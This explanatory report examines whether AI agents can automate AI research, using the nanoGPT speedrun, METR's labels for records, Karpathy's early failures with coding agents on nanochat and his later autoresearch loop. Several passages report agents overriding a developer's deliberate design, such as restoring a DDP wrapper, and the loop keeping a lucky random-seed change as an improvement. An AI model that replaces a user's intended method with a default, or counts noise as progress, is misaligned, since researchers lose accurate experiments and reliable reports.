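# Can AI Systems Automate AI Research and Discover New Techniques? Practitioner Reports and the Evidence That Tests Them

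## What it would mean for AI to discover new techniques in AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems better: choosing questions, designing methods, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a growing part of this work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Researchers disagree about whether such systems can discover new techniques or only apply ones that people have already found.

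An AI system that improves AI could help build a better successor, which could then do the same, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. According to Fortune (2026), some people hope this would bring a breakthrough in alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values, while many safety experts fear an "intelligence explosion" in which other capabilities improve faster than alignment. How far the process could go depends partly on whether AI can discover new techniques. A system that only applies published techniques can speed up research until it has used all the ones worth applying, after which further progress depends on people publishing more. Discovering its own techniques would remove that limit, though the system would still need processors to test them.

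### What AI researchers do

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, breaks the research work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). (O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations task by task.) The tasks fall into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. OpenAI has since used these phases to classify what its own researchers ask of AI.

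Suppose a researcher suspects that a different way of adjusting a model would shorten its training. Someone must decide whether the idea deserves weeks of work and a share of the company's processors. Design means turning the idea into a definite method and an engineering plan. Building means writing the code and preparing the data. Running means launching the experiments, watching them for faults and maintaining the hardware. Epoch AI also includes serving finished models to the public in this stage. Analysis means checking whether the gain is real and where it came from. Communication means reporting the finding to colleagues, who then decide what to do next.

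Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person mostly directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, and they are most useful for showing that "automating AI research" could mean sixty different things.

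In an earlier round of interviews, researchers told Epoch AI that implementing ideas takes much longer than coming up with hypotheses (*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, 2024). They also expected engineering to be easier to automate than generating ideas. If they were right, automation would take over researchers' slowest work first, but with diminishing returns. If coding takes half of a project's time, an agent that codes instantly can at most double the project's speed. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate, and the supply of computing power, to become the bottlenecks in its own laboratory.

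### How a language model learns

A language model is a very large formula whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets them. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A loss function scores how wrong the prediction was, and the computer works out the gradient: how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Each weight then moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols,

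wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − λ∇f(wₜ),

where wₜ stands for the weights at step t, f for the loss, ∇f for its gradient and λ for the learning rate, which fixes the length of the step. A training run repeats this thousands of times or more.

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that researchers choose before training, unlike the weights, which training adjusts. The weights overshoot if the learning rate is too high, and training takes longer than necessary if it is too low. Another hyperparameter is the batch size, the amount of text used in each step. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into updates, and the formula above is the simplest one. Until recently almost everyone used a more elaborate optimizer called AdamW, which sets the step size for each weight separately, based on that weight's past gradients.

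A model can score well on its training text by memorising it, so researchers judge it by its validation loss, the prediction error on text held out from training. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives each correct next token, so a loss of 3.28 means that this probability is typically e⁻³·²⁸, or about 1 in 27.

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs programs and acts on the results over many steps. Earlier autocomplete tools only suggested the next lines of code. An agent works within a harness, which is the set of instructions, tools, memory files and rules that its users give it. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a typical harness, made up mainly of text files: one with the rules, one with the goal, a plan that the agent kept rewriting, and a log from which a new copy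 of the agent could continue the work.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

Prime Intellect, a company that develops tools for autonomous research, had set its agents to work on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that recurs throughout the literature on this subject. The contest began in 2024 from a training script by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and his collaborators, which took 45 minutes to train a small copy of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) invites anyone to do it faster. The model must reach a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 processors. Contestants may not alter the streams of training and validation text, and because results vary by chance, they must submit enough runs to show that their average meets the target at p < 0.01. A later rule bans some slow compiler settings. Nearly everything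 else is open to change, including the structure of the model. Jordan has enforced the ban on altering the text. In January 2025 one contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes, which would have been a record, by dividing the text into tokens differently, and Jordan listed the run as interesting but outside the rules.

On the main track, which uses a model of 124 million weights, contestants had cut the time to 1.43 minutes by March 2026, according to METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. A medium track uses a model of 350 million weights and a target of 2.92. On a third track, the one Prime Intellect's agents entered, the model and data are fixed, and contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning rate and the starting values of the weights. Entries on that track are scored by the number of training steps, with no time limit,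 so an optimizer that takes longer per step but needs fewer steps can win.

The contest's best-known product is an optimizer called Muon. Most of a language model's weights are stored in matrices, or grids of numbers, and Muon treats each matrix as a whole, while AdamW treats every number separately. For each one, Muon keeps a matrix of running averages of recent gradients. Any matrix can be written as a product USVᵀ, where U and Vᵀ describe directions and S lists how strongly the matrix acts along each. A few directions tend to dominate ordinary updates. Muon replaces the matrix of averages with something close to UVᵀ, so all directions count about equally, including rare ones that may matter for learning. Computing U, S and V exactly would take too long, so Muon passes the matrix five times through a procedure that applies the polynomial 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵ to every strength in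 S. The strengths then lie roughly between 0.68 and 1.13, and Jordan and his collaborators found that this approximation works well enough.

Muon cut the speedrun record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the optimizer improved sample efficiency, the amount learned from a given quantity of text, by more than 30% while adding less than 3% to running time. Developers have since used it to train much larger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese model's developers used Muon for most of its parts because training converged faster and more stably, and kept AdamW for the rest.

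### Coding, tuning and originating

Arguments about AI and research often run together three abilities that a system can have separately. One is writing unfamiliar code correctly, which means turning an idea into a working program when there is no close precedent to copy. Karpathy's complaint in October 2025 that coding agents had been of no net use on nanochat, his small chatbot codebase, was about this ability. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) uses the speedrun to test a similar ability. An agent receives the script of one record, with or without a hint, and has to reproduce the next improvement, so it could pass every item without having an idea of its own.

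Another ability is improving a system by tuning its settings and recombining known methods. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, made a standard training recipe for a model of 100 million weights up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate. An agent that only tunes can therefore be very useful. The result also shows that a new method can look impressive only because nobody tuned the old one it was compared with.

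The remaining ability is originating a method, which is what people are asking about when they ask whether AI can advance the field. Prime Intellect's experience suggests that the gap between tuning methods and originating them can be wide. Its agents beat the human baseline when they could draw on other contestants' public work. In a session where the harness required every idea to pass a novelty check, they produced plenty of ideas but could not make any of them work.

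METR makes the same distinctions in more detail. It classifies each of the speedrun's records by provenance, meaning where the idea came from, and by depth, meaning how far from obvious it was.

| Label | Meaning | Example from the speedrun |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | The contributor applied a technique from a paper or library directly | Flash Attention 3, a library that speeds up part of the model's arithmetic (record 29) |
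| Adapted | The contributor substantially modified existing work | A pattern of shortcut connections from U-nets, a design for processing images (record 11) |
| Invented | The core idea originated in the speedrun | Paired Head Attention, a new form of the mechanism by which tokens draw on one another (record 58) |
| Shallow | A trivial use of a library, or a change of hyperparameter | Halving a cap on the model's output scores, from 30 to 15 (record 18) |
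| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the batch size in three phases during training (record 46) |
| Deep | A novel idea, or a non-obvious borrowing from another area | Bigram Hash Embedding, which feeds information about pairs of tokens into every layer (record 62) |
| Breakthrough | A new research contribution that others adopt widely | Muon (record 3) |

The depth of a contribution is a poor guide to the size of its gain. Record 12 cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes, one of the largest single steps in the contest, and the contributor essentially just moved the code to a newly released library. The labels are also one METR researcher's judgments, made with the help of a coding agent. A breakthrough by this definition requires wide adoption, so a record from last month cannot yet be one, whether a person or an AI produced it.

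A new technique can build on existing ideas. Jordan traces a central step of Muon to a draft by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who had suggested the same kind of iteration for computing an older optimizer, Shampoo. Bigram Hash Embedding combines an idea from 2017 with ideas from a later DeepSeek design. If we dismissed an AI system's discovery because its ingredients were already published, we would have to dismiss Muon too. It is fairer to judge a discovery by whether the combination was obvious beforehand and whether it works.

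### Why the tests are small

METR (2026) points out that it may take millions of dollars of computing to find out whether a new training method for the largest models is valuable. A speedrun attempt takes under two minutes, so even the repeated runs that the rules require are fairly cheap. The score is a single number. Progress has come in regular steps, so researchers can ask how much human effort each step took and compare an agent's spending with it. The contest also protects against comparisons with a poorly tuned baseline, because each newcomer has to beat a record that rivals have already tried hard to improve.

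A technique that works on a small, cheap model may fail on a large one. Wen and colleagues found that optimizers in the Muon family trained small models up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights. Contests between small models can also undervalue ideas that work better at scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* summarises experiments in which the gains from new algorithms grew with the computing power behind the model. Jordan concedes that some speedrun tricks are unlikely to scale, but he points to a run at 1.5 billion weights in which the contest's methods matched the larger GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version.

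METR also raises the problem of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains a test's answers or the ideas behind them. An agent that starts from the latest record can't have seen the next one, but nothing can remove from its training data the published papers that a later record might draw on. Contest organisers also settle much of what Epoch AI files under "decide" by choosing the problem and the measure of success, which someone has to do in ordinary research.

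### What different kinds of evidence can show

A practitioner's account of a real project gives more detail than any benchmark, but it covers only one person's code and the models available that month. Controlled tests in which models implement research ideas isolate the skill of writing unfamiliar code. METR notes that most such benchmarks have no human baseline or only a short one, and an agent may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve anything that experts have already optimised.

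Public contests set that harder target, but their records omit the failures and seldom show how much a human guided the agent or what the attempt cost. Open-ended searches, in which agents propose new model designs with few constraints, come closer to testing originality but risk counting minor variants as discoveries. Experiments on research taste, the skill of choosing problems and experiments and interpreting their results, test the deciding and designing that contests leave out.

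A documented discovery can show that an AI system is able to find something new, but not how often it does so, because people publish the successes. Measurements inside AI companies cover the work that matters most for the pace of progress, but the easiest things to count, such as lines of code, are hard to convert into research progress, and researchers' estimates of their own productivity may be unreliable. The overall rate at which models improve reflects the combined effect of everything that contributes to progress, but it can be measured only after the better models exist, and an analyst still has to separate the AI's contribution from that of human researchers and additional computing power.

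## Karpathy's report that coding agents failed on nanochat

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy gave a practitioner's account that many readers took as evidence against automated AI research. Karpathy co-founded OpenAI, led the computer vision team for Tesla's Autopilot and now runs Eureka Labs, a company that teaches people to build neural networks. That month he released *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), a codebase that covers every stage of making a small chatbot, from dividing text into tokens to serving the finished model on a web page. Eight H100 processors can run the whole sequence in about four hours, for about $100. The code has 8,304 lines in 44 files, and Karpathy wrote nearly all of it by hand.

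In reply to a question, Karpathy wrote that he had tried Anthropic's Claude agent and OpenAI's Codex "a few times" and found them "net unhelpful". He suggested that the repository might be "too far off the data distribution", meaning too unlike the code in the models' training data. A reader copied his post into a discussion on the programming forum Hacker News. The remark spread partly because Karpathy had coined the term "vibe coding" for letting a model write a program without reading the result. Slashdot's *OpenAI Cofounder Builds New Open Source LLM 'Nanochat'* (2025) relayed a Gizmodo story that contrasted the remark with his association with vibe coding. The contrast was less ironic than the headlines suggested, since Karpathy had recommended vibe coding for throwaway weekend projects and intended nanochat as teaching material.

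### The interview

Karpathy gave a fuller account within days, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He had spent a little more than a month on nanochat. He described three ways of working with code. Some programmers reject language models and write everything themselves, which he thought was probably a mistake by then. Others hand whole tasks to an agent. Karpathy worked in between. He went to where the code belonged, typed the first few characters and let autocomplete propose the rest, which was right most of the time.

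Karpathy did use agents for some jobs. They were good at boilerplate, the routine code that programmers copy between projects, because the internet is full of examples. He called nanochat "intellectually intense" code in which everything had to be arranged precisely. He thought the agents kept misreading it because they remembered the usual way of doing things, which he had not followed.

Karpathy also complained that the agents filled the code with try-catch statements, which intercept errors so that a program can keep running. A commercial product may need that protection, but Karpathy had deliberately built assumptions into nanochat and didn't need it. The agents also called deprecated functions, which a library's developers no longer recommend, spoiled the style of the code, and made it longer and more complicated. He could clean up the code, but then he gained nothing by using the agents.

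### Averaging gradients across eight processors

Karpathy's main example concerns training on several graphics processors (GPUs) at once. Each of the eight GPUs holds a complete copy of the model and receives a different share of the text. GPU number i computes a gradient, gᵢ, for its share by working backwards through the model from the loss, a stage called the backward pass. If each GPU then updated its copy with its own gradient alone, the eight copies would drift apart. They all need the average,

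g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₈) / 8,

which is the gradient of the loss over all the text together, provided the shares are equal in size.

Programmers who use PyTorch, the library nanochat relies on, normally leave the averaging to DistributedDataParallel (DDP), and need to do little more than wrap the model in it. PyTorch's *Distributed Data Parallel* (2026) describes the steps. DDP first copies the weights from one GPU to all the others, so that every copy of the model starts the same. It sorts the gradients into groups called buckets and attaches a function to each array of weights, which runs as soon as that array's gradient is ready. Once a bucket is full, DDP starts averaging its contents across the GPUs while the backward pass continues. By the end of the pass, every GPU holds the same averaged gradients, so the optimizer can update its copy of the model as if it were the only one.

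Nanochat's code matches Karpathy's description and has no DDP wrapper. After the backward pass, each GPU holds only its own gradient, and the optimizer averages the gradients during its step. For weights that AdamW trains, the code cuts each array into eight slices. Each GPU receives the averaged gradient for one slice, updates that slice and sends the new weights to the other seven. Muon needs whole matrices, so the code takes eight of the same shape at a time and gives each GPU the averaged gradient for one of them. That GPU runs Muon's procedure and sends the result to the others.

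All eight copies finish the step with identical weights, as they would under DDP, but each GPU does only about an eighth of the optimizer's work and stores running averages only for the weights it updates. With DDP and an ordinary optimizer, each GPU would do all of the work and store all of the averages.

The agents kept trying to put the DDP wrapper back. The wrapper is a sensible default, but Karpathy's code already synchronized gradients another way. Restoring it would have made the GPUs exchange the same information twice, though it should not have harmed the training, because averaging eight identical gradients gives the same gradient.

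The variable names in nanochat's code may have contributed to the mistake. Its training script, *base_train.py*, tracks the GPUs with variables called "ddp", "ddp_rank" and "ddp_world_size", although it does not use PyTorch's DDP wrapper. A later guide to nanochat contains the same error that Karpathy complained of. Mintlify's *distributed training* page attributes gradient averaging to DDP, while its optimizer page correctly attributes it to the optimizer. It is unclear whether a person or a model wrote the guide, but the variable names could easily mislead either.

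### Where the models helped

Karpathy named two parts of nanochat that he was content to write with a model's help. One was the code that generates a report at the end of a training run, where a mistake would do little harm. The other was the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. He had a Python version he fully understood and wanted a faster one in Rust, a programming language fairly new to him. He later published the tokenizer separately as *rustbpe*. In the notes to that package, he says that he tested the Rust version for equality with the Python one and had significant help from ChatGPT and from Claude Code running Opus 4.5, a model released after the interview.

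He also took questions to GPT-5 Pro, his preferred model at the time. If he had 20 minutes to spare, he would paste in the entire nanochat repository, which is only about 83,000 tokens, so a model can read all of it at once. He found the answers "surprisingly good" compared with what existed a year earlier.

Agents may have helped with the tokenizer and not the training code for any of three reasons. There is plenty of public Rust code to learn from, Karpathy could not easily have written the tokenizer faster himself, and he could check it automatically. He admits in the notes to *nanochat* that he had not invested much in tests, and he singles out the tokenizer as the part that has them. His account gives no way to separate the effects of these differences.

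Simon Willison had better luck with an agent on the same codebase. Soon after the release, he reported on Hacker News that he had made a nanochat model run on a Mac's CPU by letting Claude Code "hack away furiously for a while". An agent of the same period could therefore read Karpathy's model code well enough to write a working program around it. The task was easier, since the program only had to generate text from a trained model and did not have to be elegant. Even so, another user had to correct how the program handled conversation turns.

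### The argument for slower progress

Patel saw a wider implication. The usual story of very rapid AI progress has companies running thousands or millions of copies of an agent, all looking for small improvements to the design of AI models. If agents are worst at exactly this kind of work, he suggested, then a sudden acceleration like the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years, is less likely to happen soon. Karpathy agreed, and said this was why he expected progress to take longer than others did. Written out, the argument is:

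1. Language models are much worse at code that has never been written before than at familiar code.
2. Building better AI models largely means writing code that has never been written before.
3. This weakness will last for years.
4. So AI systems will not automate AI research soon.

Neither man said outright that the weakness would last, but the conclusion needs it.

#### Was nanochat new code?

Nanochat is odd evidence that models are bad at new code, because its techniques were mostly not new. *Act I*, laerdon's (2026) walkthrough of the codebase, reproduces Karpathy's list of the nanochat model's features. The list includes rotary embeddings (which encode the order of the tokens), QK norm (which rescales some of the quantities that attention compares), and ReLU² (which sets negative numbers to zero and squares positive ones). According to laerdon, anyone who has built Meta's LLaMA model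 from scratch will find the design familiar.

Contestants in the nanoGPT speedrun had adopted ReLU² and QK norm by 14 October 2024, a year before the interview, according to a copy of the contest's record table on Trendshift. Four days later they had a way to divide Muon's work among the GPUs. The routine that the agents failed to accept also had a public precedent. By July 2025 the contestants' code used the method of sharing out gradients that nanochat relies on, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* records. Karpathy acknowledges in nanochat's notes that he borrowed many ideas and some code from the contest, and a comment in the AdamW file credits its contributors.

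Patel raised this objection himself, asking why a model couldn't add the techniques when asked, since they were in published papers. Karpathy replied that the models know, "but they don't fully know". He said they could recall a technique but could not fit it into his repository's particular style and assumptions.

Readers on Hacker News argued over the same point. One thought that nanochat could not be far from the training data, since the mathematics was well understood. Another replied that familiar ideas in an uncommon combination can be as hard for a model as new ones. He said that in his own specialised work, models kept changing important formulas to the textbook version, even after he had corrected them. He eventually added comments in capital letters telling them not to change the next line.

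Karpathy's experience therefore supports only the claim that agents in autumn 2025 handled known techniques badly when the surrounding code was unconventional. That claim is too narrow to support the argument, because Karpathy never asked an agent for a new idea and so did not test whether it could produce one.

#### Is AI research mostly new code?

Much of it isn't. Writing code is only one part of the work, and several speedrun records needed little more than an existing library.

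The habit that annoyed Karpathy could do more damage in research that departs from convention than it did in nanochat. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test an optimizer with one unusual step. If the agent "corrects" that step to the standard version, the experiment will still run, but it will test the standard optimizer, and the researcher might never notice.

Some of his other complaints matter less for research than for teaching. Willison, also on Hacker News, found it unsurprising that agents had not helped much with a project whose goals were brevity and educational value. Someone who only wants to know whether an idea lowers the validation loss can tolerate ugly code and delete it afterwards, but not code that catches an error and hides a failed run. An agent can also check its work against the validation loss, while there is no comparable score for whether a program is pleasant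 to read.

#### Would the weakness last?

Karpathy himself said that his forecast of a decade was an intuition, drawn from about 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail. In a post on the interview, Willison (2025) pointed out that the forecast was about agents that could replace an employee and keep learning on the job, which is more demanding than coding. Willison replied that coding agents that are good at running tools in a loop were "here already".

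This is the most outdated part of the argument. In February 2026, Karpathy wrote that coding agents basically hadn't worked before December and basically had worked since (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported in March that he had hardly typed a line of code since December. By then, agents were improving nanochat itself.

AI could speed up research somewhat even without agents that could handle new code. Karpathy told Patel that he sees AI as a continuation of earlier programming tools, such as compilers and code editors, each of which automated a little more of the low-level work. Patel observed that those tools had made programmers more productive without starting a runaway process. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, similarly argued that a model that answers questions and helps with debugging can speed up AI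 R&D considerably, but that a runaway process would require models that can be trusted with large blocks of code.

### Other explanations for the failure

Karpathy blamed the models' memory of common code. Mowshowitz had also noticed that models keep making the same mistake because it matches what they expect. He thought the expectation was reasonable in this case, since almost nobody writes a replacement for DDP, but he faulted the models for not changing their behaviour when told about the replacement. A reader of his newsletter called this a failure of reasoning rather than knowledge.

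The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the models lacked examples of unusual code, developers could train them on more of it. If they could not prioritise the code in front of them over other code they remembered, extra examples might only teach them a few more habits. Karpathy preferred to strip out much of the memorised knowledge and keep what he calls a "cognitive core" of problem-solving ability. Mowshowitz doubted that knowing less would help.

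Poor instructions could have produced the same result. Karpathy did not describe what he told the agents, and other programmers' experience on Hacker News is mixed. One who maintains a variant of the programming language Lua said models mostly got its syntax wrong even when he supplied examples. Another had success with an obscure language by directing the model to its documentation. A third asked whether the Lua programmer had connected his agent to a compiler or similar tool so it could catch its own errors. A line in nanochat's instructions saying that the optimizer averages the gradients might have settled the disagreement about DDP, or the agents might have ignored it.

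Karpathy also disliked typing requests in English. He could show autocomplete what he wanted with far less effort by pointing to a spot in the code and typing a few letters. Mowshowitz feels the same about his own writing, because by the time he has worked out how to get a model to do something, he could have done it himself.

This could explain much of the verdict even if the agents were capable. A tool is "net unhelpful" when instructing and correcting it takes more time than it saves, and an expert has less time to save. One commenter on Hacker News argued that models are mediocre at almost everything, so people always find them worst in their own specialty. Karpathy's experience fits this, since he valued the help in Rust but not in the Python training code he knew best. An agent that could work alone overnight would not have to outperform Karpathy using autocomplete to be useful.

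He also had personal reasons to write the code himself. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrej Karpathy Says AI Agents Are Not There Yet* quotes a follow-up post in which he said he wanted to learn along the way and become a better programmer, and feared "mountains of slop" and more security holes if the industry overreached. A company trying to automate its research would share his worry about security but have less reason to care whether anyone learns from writing the code.

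Finally, Karpathy tried the agents only a few times, with the models available in one particular month. A Hacker News reader suggested asking Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 to build the same thing once they were released.

### How far one report can be trusted

Karpathy was well placed to judge the agents because he knew exactly what the code should do. He also told Patel that he used agents every day, so he wasn't hostile to them. A commenter on Hacker News gave a similar example from llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. Its maintainers were then adding support for Qwen3-Next, a new Chinese model, and had to review and fix the code that a language model had written for them. These accounts are good evidence that leading agents could fail at unconventional machine-learning code in autumn 2025, even with an expert in charge.

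Karpathy's report is weak evidence of how often the agents failed, or how badly. He didn't count his attempts or time himself with and without an agent, and programmers can misjudge how much time AI saves them. A few failures also can't show that a task is beyond a model, because a different request or a way to run tests might have changed the outcome.

Readers weighed the report differently. On LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, the person who reposted the exchange thought Karpathy was basically correct. Mowshowitz accepted that the failure was relevant evidence for longer timelines and warned against overestimating vibe coding. But he presumed that Karpathy's standards were very high and his problems unusually ill-suited to models, and a decade still seemed to him "like an eternity".

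Nobody can now repeat the trial exactly, because publishing nanochat meant that it would soon be part of the training data, as another Hacker News reader pointed out. A later agent that works well on the codebase may have learned Karpathy's conventions from the finished version, including the way he averages gradients. A fairer trial needs code that the model cannot have seen, a precise description of what to write and an automatic check of the result. Researchers have since designed benchmarks for this skill in this way.

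## Agents improving nanochat five months later

On 9 March 2026, an agent's changes to nanochat set a new record, cutting the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy had left the agent to work on the code for about two days. Five months earlier, he had found that agents were no net help on the same codebase.

### How Karpathy's way of working changed

In a January 2026 post, Karpathy wrote that in November he was writing about 80% of his code himself, with autocomplete, and leaving 20% to agents. In December the proportions reversed. By March he had handed almost all of it to agents. According to *Karpathy: Agents Flip Coding to Loopy Autonomy*, a summary of an interview he gave that month, he spent 16 hours a day directing agents, with one building a whole feature while others did research or planned. On 2 April, Karpathy (2026) wrote that much of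 his use of language models now went into organising notes and articles on research topics, and less into code.

He gave most of the credit to the models. In the February post that Willison quoted, he said they had become more coherent over long tasks and more persistent. He had also become more willing to blame himself when an agent failed. In October he had blamed the models' training data, but in the March interview, transcribed in Versolexis' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*, he said that failures tended to feel like a "skill issue", meaning that perhaps his instructions weren't good enough or he hadn't given the agent a good memory tool. This attitude leads to better instructions, but someone who always blames himself will be slow to notice what a model can't do.

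Agents succeeded on nanochat later than they did elsewhere. On 6 February, Yuchen Jin of the University of Washington reported giving two new models, Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3, a copy of the code each. They read it, ran small tests, wrote plans and launched full training runs while he slept. Jin concluded that they could optimise nanochat. According to gu-log's *Karpathy's Honest Take* (2026), the agents saved about three minutes on a run of roughly three hours, or less than 2%, and Karpathy still thought that agents could not optimise his code.

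Around the end of February, Karpathy tried eight agents at once, four running Claude and four running Codex, each with its own GPU. Their task, according to Rhodes in *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment*, was to remove a cap on the model's output scores without making the model worse. Karpathy tried several ways of organising the agents, including letting each work alone. Working in parallel caused little trouble, but the agents' scientific judgment was poor. In one example he gave, an agent "discovered" that a wider network reached a lower loss, but that network had also trained for longer, so the comparison did not show that the extra width helped. He found the agents good at carrying out a well-described idea and bad at coming up with one.

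The successful run followed within about two weeks, so better models can't explain much of the difference. Karpathy had also changed how he set the task.

### The autoresearch loop

Karpathy called the new system autoresearch and released a public version in early March. A person writes the instructions in a text file, *program.md*. The agent may edit one other file, which contains the small model, the optimizer and the training procedure in about 630 lines of Python. The data and the evaluation stay fixed. The agent then repeats these steps:

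1. Read the instructions, the training code and the results so far.
2. Choose a change and edit the training file.
3. Train a new model from scratch for five minutes, not counting the time the program takes to start.
4. Measure the model's error on the held-out text.
5. Keep the edit if the error is lower than before. Otherwise, restore the previous version.

If cₜ is the code at step t, c′ the edited version and L the error after five minutes, then

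cₜ₊₁ = c′ if L(c′) < L(cₜ), and cₜ₊₁ = cₜ otherwise.

The fixed time limit rules out the mistake February's agent made. A wider network must reach a lower loss in the same five minutes of training as the network it is compared with, even though it processes less text in that time.

The error is the validation loss expressed in bits per byte. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an ordinary English letter takes up one. If ℓᵢ is the loss on token i and B is the number of bytes in the held-out text, then

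bits per byte = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / (B × ln 2).

Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms to base 2. If tokens average 4.5 bytes, the speedrun's target loss of 3.28 per token equals 3.28 / (4.5 × 0.693), or about 1.05 bits per byte. If loss were measured per token, an agent could lower it by splitting the text into shorter tokens. Each would be easier to predict, but there would be more of them, and the model would be no better at predicting the text as a whole.

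VentureBeat's *Andrej Karpathy's new open source autoresearch lets you run hundreds of AI* reports that the agent ran 126 experiments in one overnight session and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a 2.8% reduction.

The loop tests each change with a single short run, so it can reject a method that starts slowly but would win later, or keep a change that was merely lucky. In a Hacker News thread that simonpure opened in the week of the release, a reader pointed out that the last improvement on Karpathy's chart came from the agent changing the random seed from 42 to 137. The seed only determines the random numbers used in training, so that improvement was luck. Prime Intellect's agents had a similar problem on the speedrun. Removing components one at a time showed that some of the ones they had accumulated were making results worse.

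Testing one change at a time can also miss pairs of changes that help only in combination. SkyPilot, which makes software for renting GPUs, describes in *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* how it gave the agent 16 of them so that the agent could test a whole grid of combinations at once. In the Hacker News discussion of the article (hopechong, 2026), one reader calculated that the 16 GPUs had matched the single-GPU result in an eighth of the time, using twice as much computing. Another, gwern, argued that an agent that sees each result before choosing the next experiment should need fewer experiments, and that this agent was probably making poor use of what it learned.

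### Two days and 700 experiments

For the record, Karpathy used a private version of autoresearch on a nanochat model with 12 layers. His post of 9 March says that the agent worked through about 700 changes in about two days and found about 20 that lowered the validation loss. The share of attempts that succeeded was therefore

20 / 700 ≈ 2.9%,

or one in 35. Earlier snapshots look better. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* gives 15 changes kept out of 83 in one session (18%) and 29 out of 276 in another (11%). If the second was an early stage of the two-day run, as seems likely, then some of the changes that the loop kept did not make Karpathy's final count.

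Accounts of the hardware differ because the public version needs only one GPU, while the private version used eight H100s in the session with 276 experiments. According to the notes to *nanochat*, training a 12-layer model on eight GPUs takes about five minutes. At the $24 an hour listed in the notes for such a machine, two days would cost about $1,150, excluding the cost of the agent.

Karpathy then tested the 20 changes on a 24-layer model. They still helped, and their gains added up, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). The saving in training time was

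(2.02 − 1.80) / 2.02 = 0.22 / 2.02 ≈ 10.9%,

which is the 11% that most accounts quote. At $24 an hour, it saves about $5 each time someone trains the model.

nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the file in which Karpathy documents each record, allows a check on this figure. To count, a model must beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, an average over 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. CORE is noisy. Seven identical runs of the previous record ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three of them fell short of GPT-2. The agent's version averaged 0.269 over five runs, well above the threshold. Karpathy could have shortened training further on that measure, but he also wanted the validation loss to stay below the previous record's, and there the margin was small (0.71808 against 0.71854). The 11% is therefore unlikely to be luck.

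The new version trained on 8.4% less text, using 8.7 tokens for each of the weights that Karpathy counts, down from 9.5. The rest of the 10.9% saving must have come from processing each token about 3% faster.

The other records on the leaderboard put the agent's work in proportion:

| Date (2026) | Hours | Reduction | Main change | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | – | Starting point | Karpathy |
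| 2 February | 2.91 | 4% | Less precise, faster arithmetic | Karpathy |
| 5 February | 2.76 | 5% | Double the batch size | Karpathy |
| 3 March | 2.02 | 27% | A different collection of training text | A contributor, ddudek |
| 9 March | 1.80 | 11% | About 20 changes | Agent, first round |
| 14 March | 1.65 | 8% | More tuning and new components | Agent, second round |

Each of the agent's rounds produced a larger gain than either of Karpathy's own February records. But the largest gain came from a person who tried Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset, a change that an agent unable to alter the data could not have made. Karpathy had already tested several other datasets without success.

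### What the agent changed

The clearest find concerns attention. For each token, the model gives every earlier token a score, aⱼ, and converts the scores into shares:

shareⱼ = exp(s·aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(s·aₖ).

A larger multiplier, s, concentrates attention on the highest scores. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 receive 73% and 27% of the attention if s is 1, but 88% and 12% if s is 2. A model can usually sharpen its attention by learning to produce larger scores, but nanochat's QK norm limits their size. Karpathy had not added a multiplier to compensate, so attention was spread too evenly across tokens, and the agent added one.

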